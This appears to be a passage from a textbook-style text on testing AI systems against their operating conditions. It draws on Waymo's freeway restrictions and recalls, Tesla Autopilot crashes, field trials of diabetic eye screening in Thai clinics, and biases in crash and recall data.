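The incidents resumed after the June remedy. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

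On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working. The department also noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections. It has set no date for lifting the restriction, which will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work. According to Potter, this includes showing that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

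Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, although California's order applies only within the state. The company told Newsweek that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. It says the closed-lane events happened in unusual circumstances, caused no collisions or injuries and were "largely isolated".

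Outsiders can't judge whether the incidents were "isolated" without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or, better, how many closures they encountered. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, where the company says its mileage is still limited, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes it cites is not direct evidence about freeway safety. Even if the comparison had included freeways, these incidents would not have changed the figure, because nobody crashed.

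A rule against entering closed lanes would rely on the car recognising the closure, which the cars had failed to do. Excluding all freeways is a broader restriction, but a car can follow it using a map, whatever its cameras detect. The flood restriction works the same way. An exclusion protects people only if something other than the faulty function can enforce it, and such exclusions usually rule out many harmless conditions too.

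### Stopping correctly and then moving off

Waymo issued its second November recall because its cars might stop for a police officer directing traffic by hand but then fail to stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

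Waymo had already recalled its software for a similar fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights went off or the bus folded away its stop sign. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update had failed to fix the fault. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo had installed the update.

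A test that ends once the car has stopped would miss both faults. The scenario has to continue until the officer or the bus driver releases the traffic, and it should include a lorry passing between the car and the officer. Whether this counts as a missing condition depends on how detailed the list is. The list may well have included "officer directing traffic" but perhaps not "officer hidden for four seconds after signalling stop".

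### Autopilot outside its intended roads

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver has to supervise it. In May 2016, a Model S using it near Williston, Florida, drove under a lorry crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2017. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to limited-access highways, where traffic does not cross, but the car let drivers use it on other roads. The driver had used the system for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes.

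The board recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but Tesla had not formally done so when the board's chair wrote to the company about it in October 2021.

By then, a very similar crash had occurred. In March 2019, a Model 3 travelling at about 69 mph near Delray Beach, Florida, hit a lorry crossing its path, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. The contributing factors it listed included Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits.

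Tesla told the board that ODD limits do not apply to a system of this kind, because the driver decides where it is suitable. This argument has some force, because ordinary cruise control also works on any road and people don't expect it to be restricted. But Autopilot steers as well, which makes it easier for a driver to stop paying attention, and ISO would require a developer to analyse such foreseeable misuse. A technical limit was also feasible, since General Motors restricted Super Cruise to mapped highways from its launch in 2017.

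In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in the United States after an NHTSA investigation. The software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function away from controlled-access highways, and suspended use of the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not restrict the function to suitable roads. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because more crashes had followed and owners could reverse some of the changes. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including the steering function as standard on new cars in the United States.

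Both Florida crashes happened on roads that the system's manual excluded, so more tests on limited-access highways could not have prevented them. Drivers could ignore the manual, just as a clinic can ignore the intended-use statement for a medical device.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In 2019, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme to test a Google network that detects diabetic eye disease. The network found about 97% of the cases that needed referral, whereas the programme's graders found about 74%. All the photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough for a diagnosis.

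Beede and colleagues then observed the system in 11 Thai clinics and published *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). During the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Patients' pupils open wider in the dark, which makes a clear photograph easier to take, but only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Slow internet connections also delayed patients' results, and at one clinic a two-hour outage halved the number of patients screened that day.

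The network rejected those 393 images as ungradable rather than misdiagnosing them, which is the behaviour specified in the driver-monitoring camera's third requirement. But the fallback was to send the patient to a specialist, often at a hospital some distance away, and nurses were frustrated when a small blur led to a referral they thought unnecessary. The team later changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed rejected images first. The accuracy test had measured P(correct | gradable), but the clinics also needed to know P(gradable), which depends on their rooms and equipment.

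Later field studies are more encouraging. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported that the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases among 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked images in the same programme. The 2019 study used a milder stage of disease as its threshold, so its detection rate is not directly comparable with the system's rate in 2022.

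Brant and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites and had ophthalmologists regrade their photographs. The system had found 97% of the severe cases. This figure again covers only gradable photographs, which made up 3,941 of the 4,537 in the sample. Because the patients were chosen at random, and not because something had gone wrong, the study gives a failure rate that incident reports could not.

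### Biases in recall and accident data

Incident reports describe failures and usually say little about the hours when nothing happened. They show how common a condition is among failures, P(c | failure), when engineers want to know how often the system fails in that condition:

P(failure | c) = P(c | failure) × P(failure) / P(c)

A database of crashes does not contain P(c), the share of miles driven in condition c, so it is not enough on its own to work out how dangerous that condition is. Suppose 30% of a fleet's crashes happen in rain. If 10% of its miles are in rain, a wet mile is almost four times as dangerous as a dry one, but if 30% are, the two are equally dangerous.

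Measuring even a simple safety trend requires mileage data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found almost no trend in the number of reported self-driving incidents. The number per million miles fell slightly, but the decline could be due to chance. The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California, because the study had no other mileage data.

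Reporting rules also distort comparisons. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor contact that damages property, while NHTSA estimates that 60% of human crashes with only property damage never reach the police. Jang describes a problem with using towing as a sign of a severe crash. In the federal reports, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159. Driverless cars are usually the ones that get hit, often while stationary, so damage does not explain this difference well. Operators also collect cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is light.

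Operators write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions and compared the results with the reports' structured fields, such as which part of each car was hit. According to those fields, the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. In 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment, the model classified the crash as one that would not have needed a police report, and the description never mentioned the airbag.

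Recalls are an even poorer measure of danger. Waymo's filings cover every vehicle with the affected software, so 4,488 is the size of the fleet, not the number of cars that made a mistake. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault. Waymo owns its cars and can examine their recordings, and it operates in cities where bystanders film them. Tesla's cars mostly belong to private owners, and NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla largely learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. A maker may therefore have few recalls because its product is safer or because it knows less about what the product does.

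### Returning findings to the list

After an incident, engineers can usually restrict a system much faster than they can repair it. Waymo restricted its system on the day of the flood. A permanent repair takes longer because it affects the evidence as well as the software.

Suppose drivers report that the invented driver-monitoring camera loses track of their gaze when they wear a face mask. The supplier adds "face covering: none; mask" to its list. This raises the number of combinations from 540 to 1,080 and the number of pairs of values from 128 to 164. Test 1 grows from 900 to 1,800 glances per mounting position. The team also has to label its old recordings for masks. If nobody in them wore one, the recordings cover half of the new list, and the team has to add "and no mask" to its earlier claim that the camera works "with any listed eyewear".

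If the team retrains the network on masked faces, it should also repeat the old tests, because retraining can make the network worse on faces it used to handle. The team could instead exclude masks from the operational design domain, but the camera would then have to detect them, and the car would need another way to check on the driver all winter.

To widen the domain again, the team needs to set a pass mark in advance. California's conditions for reopening its freeways contain no published number, so the target used here is hypothetical. If cars must enter a closed lane at fewer than one in every thousand closures they meet, the failure-free rule requires 2,995 different closures without a mistake. The test should count closures rather than freeway miles, because most miles contain no closure. An operator would have to record every closure its cars meet, including those they handle correctly.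 The UN's new reporting duties cover serious events, but nobody has to report that a car stayed out of a closed lane.
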